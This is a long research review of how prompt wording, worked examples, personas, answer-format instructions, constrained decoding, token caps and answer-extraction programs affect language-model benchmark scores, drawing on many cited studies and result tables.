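In 2022, a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning added 61 points to a model's score. More recent tests found that such a request helps reasoning models little, if at all. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that it brought only marginal gains and made the models take 20% to 80% longer. The newsletter *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026) reports gains of 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini. The PetriBench comparison found no clear benefit.

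Two narrower studies also suggest that wording has little effect. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried five paraphrases of the system prompt on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason about maths, and its accuracy on MATH-500 changed only modestly. *ReasonIF* (2025) concludes that reasoning models are largely insensitive to wording, but it tested only one alternative prompt on three models. It also scored how well the models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning, so its results don't show whether different wording would change how many problems they solve.

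The largest spread on hard questions comes from *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), which tried 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics problems and got average scores from 36% to 54%. Each prompt's score was the average of three runs, with a standard error of about three points. With that much noise, the best and worst of 17 equally good prompts would differ by about ten points on average. The observed difference of 18 points is well above that, so some prompts probably were better than others, but the true range is likely smaller than 18 points.

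Some of the thermodynamics prompts also prescribed a method, so they differed in content as well as wording. Those that told the model to eliminate wrong options did worse than the rest, which is consistent with Gemini's result on Ku's expert prompt, which also prescribed elimination. Minimal prompts did about as well as several of the elaborate ones. A prescribed method may replace a better one that the model would have chosen itself, though neither study tests this directly.

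Results on very small benchmarks need even more caution. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) tested ten models without a thinking phase, wording the same instructions as statements, questions, exclamations and commands. The largest shift they report is 16.7 points, or five of 30 problems, for Qwen2.5-72B on AIME when tokens were sampled randomly. When the model always chose the most likely next token, its scores differed by 6.7 points, or two problems. Output was capped at 2,048 tokens, so a style that led to longer answers could also have lost points through truncation.

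A model's total score can stay stable across prompt wordings even when many of its answers change. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a study of four models, found that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the particular combination of wording and question. Different wordings did better on different questions, and much of this cancelled out in the average. The average is what matters for comparing two models on a large test, but the wording can still matter to someone who asks a single question.

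### Why thinking might absorb the wording

A model that answers at once settles its answer in the first few tokens after the prompt. Suppose it gives option B a 51% probability and option C 49%. A line break that moves two percentage points from B to C is enough to change the answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. It can restate the problem and detect its own misreadings, and by the end it has written most of the text it is working from.

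A more modest explanation is that reasoning models already do what the best early prompts got models to do. "Let's think step by step" worked because it made a model write out its working. A model trained to do this on every question gains little from being asked. A prompt that forbids visible working also does little harm, since it doesn't stop the thinking phase. That would explain why Ku's letter-only prompt didn't lower the models' scores.

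The small effect of asking for steps supports this second explanation, but it doesn't show that thinking also makes a model less sensitive to changes in layout or vocabulary. Testing that would require running the same set of wordings with thinking on and off. Ku turned thinking off for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their scores to 95.5% and 95.4%, but used only one prompt for this.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off as they judged robots' actions from images. Reasoning made Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Flash more sensitive to paraphrased instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust, and GPT-5.1 more robust. Judging robots from images is very different from solving maths problems, but the results show that reasoning does not always remove the effect of wording.

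Indirect evidence comes from how consistently a model gets the same question right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested models' recall of facts. In six models trained to think, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking increased the share of questions they reliably got right. In three Gemma 3 models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to, reasoning reduced that share. If trained thinking leads different attempts to the same right answer, it might do the same for different wordings, but the study didn't vary the wording.

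The prompt can also change how long a model thinks. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on MATH-500 problems, presented either alone or with a much longer input. The longer input cut average thinking from 8,003 tokens to 3,762, a drop of 53%. With thinking off, responses became only 19% shorter. So a change to the prompt can affect a reasoning model's working more than a non-reasoning model's, even if the final answers stay the same. Under a tight token cap, the longer prompt could even lead to a higher score, because more responses would fit.

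### Do worked examples help or hurt?

In 2022, worked examples clearly helped if they fit the task. In the study by Kojima and colleagues, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% on MultiArith when the prompt included eight examples with their reasoning written out, compared with 78.7% for the best single-sentence instruction. With examples from a multiple-choice quiz about everyday knowledge, the same model scored 27.0%.

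The advice on worked examples has reversed for reasoning models. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that they lowered R1's performance. One possible reason is that a model may imitate the length of the examples, writing only ten lines on a problem that needs several pages because the sample solutions were ten lines long. The examples also make the prompt longer, which may shorten the model's thinking, as longer input did in *Reasoning Shift*.

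*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian technology company Yandex, found that prompt examples with longer reasoning generally raised scores on MATH-500. On harder problems, examples can limit how long a model reasons, so Yandex used zero-shot prompts there. The models tested were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants and so depend more on examples to show them what to do. GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without examples.

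The report gives scores for three of these models on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with and without an example in the prompt. Each score is the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt.

| Base model | One worked example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

With one example the three models are tied, and without it they are up to 26 points apart. We can't attribute the whole difference to the example, because Yandex also raised the temperature from 0 to 1.0 and added a penalty for repeated tokens in the zero-shot runs. But the models clearly respond differently to the combined change, so a tester who uses the same settings for every model may be determining which one scores highest.

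Examples may also make a model less sensitive to the rest of the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 50 open models process a question before and after a trivial change, such as "Answers" becoming "ANSWERS". Worked examples considerably reduced the differences, as did larger size and training to follow instructions. The paper measures how combinations of words in the question contribute to the answer inside the model. These contributions often changed even when the answer did not, so the measure doesn't show how far a score would move. Examples also require layout choices, such as the separator in the GPT-4o experiment.

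### Personas, tone and framing

Many prompting guides recommend giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class physics expert". In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this on difficult academic questions and found that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, and that an expert in the wrong field sometimes lowered it. Their six models included the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, according to the reading notes *Basil et al 2025*. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas seemed promising when language models first came out, but "it matters less today" (*Why you shouldn't ask chatbots to act like an expert*). Ku's expert prompt didn't help either, but it combined the persona with a method, so the effects of the two could have cancelled out.

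Personas with little knowledge do affect accuracy. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* reports that telling a model it is a toddler consistently lowered accuracy, while telling it that it is a layperson had effects that varied by model. Unlike a stray colon, the toddler persona changes the task. A toddler wouldn't know the answer to a graduate-level question, so a model that plays the part well should get it wrong, and the lower score partly reflects the model following the prompt.

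Adding irrelevant passages, which lowered accuracy in Akimitsu's economics problems, also differs from rewording a problem because it gives the model something new to interpret. Such a test measures how well a model ignores distractions, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't conflict with the small effects of paraphrases.

There is little evidence about how tone alone affects reasoning models. *From Canonical to Complex* notes that personas and emotional framing can change a response's style and length but rarely change the reasoning behind it. The exclamations in *RCScore* isolate tone better, but that study covered only models without a thinking phase.

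When a test measures conduct, such as whether a model flatters the user or what it judges to be right, the tester first has to decide which changes in wording should leave the response the same. Presenting a request as hypothetical, for example, may give the model a good reason to respond differently. Maths problems don't require this decision because each has one correct answer under every wording, so any change in the score is an error by the model or the harness.

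*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five recent models with thinking on and off. Each model judged ten moral scenarios, each worded in two ways, and gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings in at least nine. Thinking didn't improve this consistency, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 went from ten matches to nine with it on. The study also changed the demographic details of the people in ten other scenarios. With thinking on, the number of these scenarios with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5.

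All of these changes involve only one or two scenarios, and the margin of error on each paraphrase result is about ±20 points. A verdict can also flip between two calls with the same prompt, so a tester needs to run the original prompt repeatedly for comparison.

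## Do answer-format instructions make models reason worse?

Answer-format instructions rarely lower a reasoning model's score much, as long as the model can reason before it has to follow the format and has enough tokens to finish. Models that answer without a thinking phase can lose several points when the prompt specifies a format such as JSON. Some have lost 25 points or more when the format was long or software enforced it.

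JSON is a text format that programs can read easily. It puts each piece of information in a named field, and a schema lists the fields a response must contain. For the problem about Janet's ducks, a valid response might be `{"reasoning": "16 - 3 - 4 = 9, 9 * 2 = 18", "answer": 18}`.

### Three possible costs

The format instruction itself may lower the score, because the model has to follow the format while it works on the problem. The model may also write shorter or different reasoning than it would in plain text.

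Enforcing the format may harm reasoning further. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, masks the invalid tokens at each step (Red Hat, 2025) and picks the next token from the rest. Each valid token's new probability is its original probability divided by the total for all valid tokens.

If a schema puts a numeric answer first, the model has to output a number before it has worked anything out. After `"answer":`, it might give 90% of its probability to words that begin an explanation, 6% to the digit 1 and 4% to the digit 2. The schema allows only digits there, so the probability of 1 rises to 60% and that of 2 to 40%.

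That example also involves a third problem, the loss of room to reason. A schema can cause this by having no field for reasoning, by putting the answer before the reasoning, or by being so long that the response hits the token cap. This can happen with or without constrained decoding, so a study that changes the prompt, the schema and the decoder together can't show which change lowered the score.

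### How the dispute began

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions substantially reduce reasoning ability. They tested five models of the time, none of them a reasoning model, with up to nine variants of each prompt. These are average GSM8K scores for four of the models when the prompt only requested the format:

| Model | Plain text | JSON, no schema | JSON with a schema |
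|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Asking for JSON without a schema substantially lowered only LLaMA's score. Adding the schema lowered scores far more, but not all of that drop came from reasoning errors. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of Claude's JSON responses on GSM8K could not be parsed, which could account for nearly all of its 63-point drop. Only 0.13% of GPT-3.5's responses could not be parsed, so its 27-point drop needs another explanation.

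The order of the fields may be one reason for lower scores. OpenAI's JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema. With it on, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every response on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. The model therefore answered without reasoning first, which is known to lower scores on such tasks in any format.

Will Kurt works at .txt, which sells software for constrained decoding. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the plain-text and JSON prompts were not comparable. One prompt for the last-letter task included the instruction "You must use the tool" but named no tool, gave no schema and never mentioned JSON, so a low score with that prompt is weak evidence that answering in JSON makes models reason worse.

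Kurt reran three of the tasks on LLaMA-3-8B with better prompts and constrained decoding. Scores rose from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects. Kurt concludes that structure improves performance, but the last-letter test had 150 questions, so its gain is about six more correct answers. The reruns better support the claim that a clear prompt can prevent a large drop in scores, at least for this model. Kurt's last-letter prompt also included a worked example, so that test was not zero-shot.

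Even with better prompts, the question remained open for other models. In a later rerun, Castillo's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* found that Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.15% on shuffled objects in plain text and 86.18% with a JSON schema. Schall and de Melo's *The Hidden Cost of Structure* tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often hurt models trained to follow instructions.

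Tam and colleagues also found that answer formats could help with classification, where a model picks from a fixed list of labels. JSON mode considerably raised Gemini's score on a medical diagnosis task with 49 possible diseases. Ruling out invalid labels may prevent some mistakes, but restricting the format doesn't help with a maths problem until the model has found the answer.

### Request or decoder?

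In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles. The schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and the token limit was 8,192.

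With thinking off, the request alone lowered the open-weight models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues examined 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format. At least one of the two steps had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the request alone had a significant effect.

They therefore put most of the blame on the prompt. Verma reached the opposite conclusion after testing three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs each and thinking off:

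| Condition | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Cost of request (points) | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Cost of enforcement (points) | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

Verma concludes that asking for JSON hardly lowers scores, but that enforcing it does, by an amount that depends on the model.

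The two studies' results on enforcement differ less than their conclusions suggest. The 1.6-point average from Lee and colleagues covers four formats and three benchmarks. For JSON on MATH-500 alone, their figures show that requesting the format lowered scores by an average of 6.6 points and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. The effect of enforcing JSON ranged from a gain of 0.8 points for OLMo 3.1 32B to a loss of 10.9 for SmolLM3 3B. With LaTeX on the same problems, enforcement reduced the average loss, mostly because of one model. An average close to zero can therefore include a large loss for a particular model and format.

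The disagreement about the request is harder to explain, because both studies tested the same model, Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The request raised the model's score by 4.2 points in Verma's test, but lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.0% to 74.6% in the zero-shot version of the test by Lee and colleagues. The studies used different problems, prompts and scoring, which could explain the difference.

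Verma's plain-text scores may also be too low. GPT-OSS 20B scored 73.8% in Verma's test, but Guedes de Souza and Panisson got 94.9% from it on the full GSM8K test with a cap of 4,096 tokens. If some plain-text responses hit a cap, or the extractor missed their answers, JSON could have appeared to help only because it made responses shorter or their answers easier to extract. Verma caught one such problem in the first run, where Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in plain text because thinking was on and the token limit cut off its responses. Verma then turned thinking off and repeated the test.

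An error of that kind in the plain-text baseline can't explain Llama's 25.3-point loss, which comes from comparing two JSON conditions. But Verma doesn't report what the wrong responses looked like. The constraint may have led the model to skip its working, as in the example with the answer field, or it may have disrupted the working. A better schema could fix the first problem but perhaps not the second.

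Lee and colleagues offer some evidence on how format instructions make answers worse. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs, the response in the required format was shorter than the plain-text one, and the median difference over all pairs was 162 tokens shorter. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. This fits the idea that format instructions make models cut their working short.

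With a request alone, 24.1% of the answers that were right in plain text became wrong. Plain-text accuracy averaged 61.5%, so that is a loss of about 15 points. The average score fell by only about 4 points, so roughly 11 points' worth of answers must have changed from wrong to right. Many of the changes in both directions would probably have occurred without any change of format, because each condition had only one randomly sampled response per question.

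Valid JSON also doesn't show that an answer is right. Constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

### When the schema uses up the tokens

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested a much longer schema on 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection. The model had to restate the problem, classify it, rate its difficulty, and list every known value with its unit and role. It also had to describe a strategy and possible pitfalls, check every step, and suggest another way to verify the result before giving the answer. The instruction was 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for a simple request to think step by step.

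Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the simple request and 52.5% with the long schema, at a cap of 2,048 tokens. Fan then raised the cap:

| Prompt | Token cap | Truncation rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, step by step | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Long JSON schema | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Long JSON schema | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Long JSON schema | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

The higher cap recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 lost points, so most of the loss came from Haiku running out of tokens. The schema raised L, the truncation formula's term for the number of tokens the model needs to reach its answer. The remaining gap is about five problems out of 100, too few to establish that the schema also made Haiku reason worse.

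Fan also wrote a plain-text prompt that asked for the same analysis without JSON. With a 2,048-token cap, Haiku scored 80.7% with plain text and 52.5% with JSON. Fan attributes this further drop to the format itself, but with an 8,192-token cap, Haiku scored higher with JSON than it had with plain text at the lower cap. The comparison therefore shows that Haiku needed more tokens to answer in JSON, not that JSON made it worse at maths.

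GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fell from 62.3% to 34.3% even though none of its responses hit the cap, and a cap of 8,192 didn't help. It scored 53.7% with the detailed plain-text prompt, so about nine of the 28 lost points came from the extra demands and about 19 from having to meet them in JSON. This is Fan's best evidence that a format can interfere with reasoning even when the response has room to finish.

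A second test varied the length of the schema. The scores are averages of three runs, except for Sonnet's with the full schema:

| What the prompt asks for | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, step by step | 92.3% | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON: answer only | 91.7% | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON: reasoning, then answer | 95.7% | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
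| JSON: approach, steps, answer | 93.7% | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| JSON: full schema | 93.0%, later 60% and 63% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

None of the models scored measurably lower with a small schema that included a reasoning field. GPT-4o-mini lost about 12 points with the medium schema, but the other three lost little or nothing until the full schema. The schemas also differ in what the model has to write, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of JSON punctuation or nesting.

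GPT-4o scored 17% with the answer-only schema because the prompt told it to respond with only `{"answer": <number>}`, which left it nowhere to work through the problem, and it has no separate thinking phase. Its score recovered to 58.7% once the schema had a reasoning field. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini did much better with the same answer-only prompt, possibly because they wrote out some working anyway. Nothing enforced the requested format, and the extractor could take the last number from any response.

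Enforcing an answer format can stop a model from reasoning before it answers. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call, the model sent only the call's arguments, with no reasoning before them, and scored 10%. When the function was optional, the model mostly ignored it and scored 57%, close to its plain-text score of 60%.

### Are strong models immune?

Fan argues that following a format uses part of a model's capacity, so strong models with capacity to spare can do it without reasoning worse. The main evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in the main test with or without the long schema.

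The later runs undermine this. Fan repeated the full-schema test on Sonnet twice and got 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable. A drop of 30 points on 100 problems is far too large to be chance. Fan attributes it to a change in how Anthropic serves the model, so he keeps the original score in the table and doesn't count the drop as a format effect.

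A change in the service may well have triggered the low scores, but that doesn't rule out a format effect. If the model had become worse overall, its plain-text scores should have fallen too. Only the long schema did badly, so the version of Sonnet in the later runs was sensitive to it. Sonnet may have begun to fill in the fields at greater length and hit the 2,048-token cap, as Haiku did. In the original test, 5% of its responses hit the cap. The truncation rate for the reruns would help test this explanation, but Fan doesn't report it.

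The results still support the narrower claim that Sonnet handles short schemas without loss, but they don't show that strong models do the same with long ones. Fan's statistical evidence for the capacity argument also depends partly on Sonnet's original results. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between capacity and the effect of JSON was 0.50, with a p-value of 0.047. With Sonnet's later score, the correlation would probably no longer be statistically significant.

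Haiku doesn't fit the capacity argument well either. Its plain-text score in the main test was almost the same as Sonnet's, but on problems that both solved, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet 94. A model that writes longer answers has less room for extra fields under a fixed token cap, whatever its ability.

Fan found a possible small loss in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. On 133 AIME problems, its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, which could be chance (p = 0.09). On GPQA-Diamond, it lost 4.0 points (p = 0.17). Pooled, the two results are significant (p = 0.024), but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data, and adding a third benchmark raises the p-value to 0.17.

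Lee and colleagues reported that the format request caused almost no loss in three newer closed models. On average, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 2.5 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. All of these tests used the small schema, so they don't contradict Haiku's collapse under Fan's long schema.

One of the newer models, GPT-5.4 nano, handled enforced JSON well, but enforced XML still lowered its MATH-500 score by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. It scored 29.5% with the XML prompt, while the previous model, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON, though they can't check this from outside.

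### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for JSON, XML or YAML on eight tasks and compared each format with plain text, under several versions of the system prompt. They report that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each counted at two thresholds for statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, two of the 24 show an effect. JSON lowered the score on shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised the score on last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%. If formats had no effect, about one of the 24 comparisons would still pass this threshold by chance.

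The results are consistent with a small format request doing GPT-4o little harm, but "no causal effect" is too strong, because the study has no equivalence test like Ku's. On a set of questions about running computer systems, the score rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the study counts this as no effect because the p-value was 0.18.

Several of the tasks were also easy for the model. GPT-4o scored about 95% on the 200 GSM8K problems in every format. The schema had only two fields, with reasoning before the answer, and nothing enforced it in the main tests. Based on the other studies, we would also expect little loss under these conditions.

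### What explains the different results?

Comparing results for the same model removes one source of disagreement. In this table, a minus sign means that the score was lower when the prompt requested JSON, without constrained decoding:

| Model | Smaller loss, or a gain | Larger loss | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.1 (Lee and colleagues, MATH-500) | −36.2 (Fan, hardest MATH problems) | Schema length, token cap, difficulty |
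| GPT-4o | −0.3 (Yuan and colleagues, GSM8K) | −12.2 (Fan, hardest MATH problems) | Schema length, difficulty |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.7 (Fan, reasoning and answer) | −22.7 (Fan, full schema) | Schema length |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.2 (Verma, GSM8K) | −9.4 (Lee and colleagues, MATH-500) | Difficulty, prompts, scoring |

The clearest evidence that schema length affects the score comes from GPT-4o-mini, since Fan used the same problems and truncation wasn't involved. For Haiku, the token cap explains most of the loss. With the 8,192-token cap that Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 84.0%, which is much closer to their result.

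The loss also tends to be larger on harder problems. With the same long schema on GSM8K, Haiku's score didn't change, GPT-4o gained two points and GPT-4o-mini lost four. On the hardest MATH problems, the same three models lost between 12 and 36 points. Hard problems need more working, so a format can cut more of it short, and the response is more likely to hit the token cap. A loss is also less likely to show on easy problems, because a model can often solve them with only part of its usual working.

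But enforcing an answer format can lower scores even on easy problems. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points, while Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 under the same constraint, so the model seems to matter most there.

Some of the disagreement may come from scoring. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with a fixed extraction program and found an average loss of 10.1 points. When they used a language model to compare the answers instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points, because the program had missed correct answers in the structured responses.

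### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Most of these tests had thinking off or used models without a thinking phase. Lee and colleagues also ran the open-weight models with thinking on, which gives a much more direct answer for reasoning models. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with zero-shot prompts, calculated from the differences they report:

| Format | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off, reformatted in a second call |
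|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 84.0% | 91.9% | – |
| JSON requested | 74.6% | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| JSON enforced | 67.7% | 93.4% | 81.4% |

With thinking off, enforced JSON lowered the model's score by 16.3 points. With thinking on, the model scored slightly higher with JSON than in plain text. It had already solved the problem before it had to follow the format, and only had to write down the result. Across all six open-weight models with thinking on, the average effect of a format on MATH-500 scores ranged from a loss of three points to a gain of one.

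The results on the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret because the 8,192-token cap was probably too low for some models with thinking on. OLMo 3 7B scored 69.3% on the logic puzzles in plain text with thinking off, but only 51.7% with it on. If the cap cut off many responses in both formats, it could hide a drop in scores caused by the format. Truncation is less of a concern on MATH-500, where thinking raised the plain-text scores of five of the six models and lowered OLMo 3 7B's by only 0.8 points.

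Most of the loss also disappeared when the model answered in plain text and then converted its answer to the required format in a second call. Scores improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with the single-call version and got worse in two.

On GPQA-Diamond, however, some models scored higher after reformatting than in plain text, two of them by an average of seven or eight points. Reformatting a finished answer shouldn't make it correct more often. The second call may have supplied an answer where the first response had none, or made an existing answer easier to extract, so part of the improvement probably isn't recovered reasoning. Adding a second call also means the test is no longer a single-call evaluation, and it roughly doubles the tokens.

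Fan tried to get the same benefit within one call by prompting the model to solve the problem in plain language and then write JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% this way, compared with 37.4% when it had to write everything in the long schema and 59.6% in plain text. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%.

But the delayed version also asked for far fewer fields, so the order wasn't the only change. Haiku scored 86.0% with the medium schema and no delay, which suggests the shorter schema was enough to restore its score. The order probably helped GPT-4o-mini, since it scored only 47.1% with the medium schema.

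Format instructions still lowered scores with thinking on when the task was to write rather than to find an answer. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate open-ended writing, and asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX lowered its rating by 6.8 points with thinking off and 8.4 with it on. Removing the markup before rating made little difference, so the lower ratings weren't simply a response to the LaTeX commands. A model can solve a maths problem before it starts formatting, but it has to write an essay in the required format.

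The other evidence on reasoning models also suggests that format instructions do little harm on questions with short answers. Yuan and colleagues found OpenAI's o3 consistently resilient to format requests, and Ku's letter-only prompt didn't lower scores on the law school test. With extended thinking on, the drop in Opus 4.7's AIME score shrank from 5.3 points to 2.3, although neither drop is distinguishable from chance.

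Constrained decoding can remove this protection if it starts before the model has finished thinking. Lee and colleagues enforced the format only after that point. If the software applies the schema from the first token, the model can't produce its usual thinking phase and can reason only in the output fields, if one allows it. Red Hat describes a vLLM feature that enforces a schema on only part of the output, so a model can write freely first. When the whole response has to be JSON, the example in OpenAI's guide to structured outputs puts a list of steps before the final answer, so the model can at least reason there.

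## Can the scoring program make a prompt look better or worse than it is?

Yes. If a prompt leads a model to write its answers in a form the extractor can't read, right answers count as wrong and the prompt looks worse than it is. In one test, a request for step-by-step reasoning appeared to lower the models' accuracy by 65 points because of the extractor, but the real drop was almost zero.

### How extractors pick an answer

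Suppose a question asks which of four objects a magnet will pick up, and the right answer is C, an iron nail. A model replies: "A magnet attracts iron, so it will pick up the nail. The answer is C. The coin in option D is copper."

| Extractor | What it does | What it finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | Takes the first character of the response | A | Wrong |
| Fixed marker | Takes the letter after "The answer is" | C | Right |
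| LaTeX box | Takes whatever is in the box | Nothing | No answer |
| Last letter | Takes the last capital letter that stands alone | D | Wrong |
| Judge model | Has a second language model compare the response with the stored answer | C | Right |

For maths problems, the last-letter rule becomes a last-number rule. Many harnesses chain several rules together. The extractor in *SEPAL* (2026) removes the thinking phase, which may mention every option before the answer. It then looks for a final-answer marker near the end and tries weaker patterns if there is none. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes an extractor that tries five patterns in order and then uses GPT-4o-mini to pick out the letter.

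The score also depends on what the harness does when every rule fails to find an answer. *ABCD* (2026) picks an option at random, which would mark about a quarter of the missing answers correct on a four-option test.

Some harnesses send the question and compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, instead of reading a written answer. This works only if the model would start its reply with the letter of its answer. The model in the example would start with the word "A", so the harness might record option A as its answer.

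Verma measured this effect with Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers with no worked examples in the prompt, and 75.8% when the harness compared option probabilities after a plain prompt with five examples. When the harness compared probabilities using a chat template, the markers that wrap a message for a chat model, the score was 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. The harness had looked for the letter where the model didn't reliably put it. A similar comparison gave a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so testers can't fix such scores by adding the same number to each.

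A short formula shows how an extractor can favour one prompt over another. Let a be the share of responses that are really right, h the share of right responses that the extractor credits, and f the share of wrong ones that it credits by mistake. Then

measured score = a × h + (1 − a) × f

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time under two prompts, and the extractor never credits a wrong answer. Under the first prompt, nearly every response contains the expected marker, so the extractor credits 98% of the correct answers (h = 98%) and the score is 78.4%. Under the second, the responses are phrased more loosely, so h is 70% and the score is 56%. The scores differ by about 22 points even though the model is equally accurate under both prompts.

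### One set of responses, three scores

To isolate the extractor's effect on the score, Verma generated Qwen3-8B's responses to all 1,319 GSM8K test problems once, with a 512-token cap, and then ran three extractors on the saved text.

| Extractor | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrases such as "answer is", or an equals sign at the end | 720 | 54.59% |

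The hash-sign rule missed answers that the model wrote anywhere but right after the marker. The loose rule failed because its patterns also matched intermediate steps. On the ducks problem, such a rule might take the 9 eggs left over instead of the correct answer, $18.

Verma inspected responses to see why the rules disagreed but doesn't report marking the full set by hand, so the test doesn't establish the true score. The last-number rule probably comes closest of the three, since a wrong solution rarely ends in the right number by chance. The rule can mark an unfinished response correct if its last number happens to match the answer, but few of this model's responses were unfinished at 512 tokens in Verma's cap test.

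An extractor can also favour some models over others. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, gave 36 open-weight models 15 zero-shot tasks and told them to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They compared the marks from a pattern-based extractor with those from a large judge model, whose verdicts matched human verdicts on 97.5% of a sample.

Llama-3 70B did not follow the requested format in over 60% of its maths responses. The extractor put its maths score 30 points too low, which lowered it by about 13 places in the ranking. Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points and about 18 places on multiple-choice questions, even though it nearly always used the marker. The loss came from answers that did not match the stored ones, perhaps because the model wrote more than the letter. Qwen-3 4B lost only three points on the same questions, so the extractor gave this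 small model an advantage over a much larger one from the same family.

*ABCD* reports a smaller problem of the same kind on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The main pattern worked on more than 95% of responses from most models, but on only 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because those models left out spaces.

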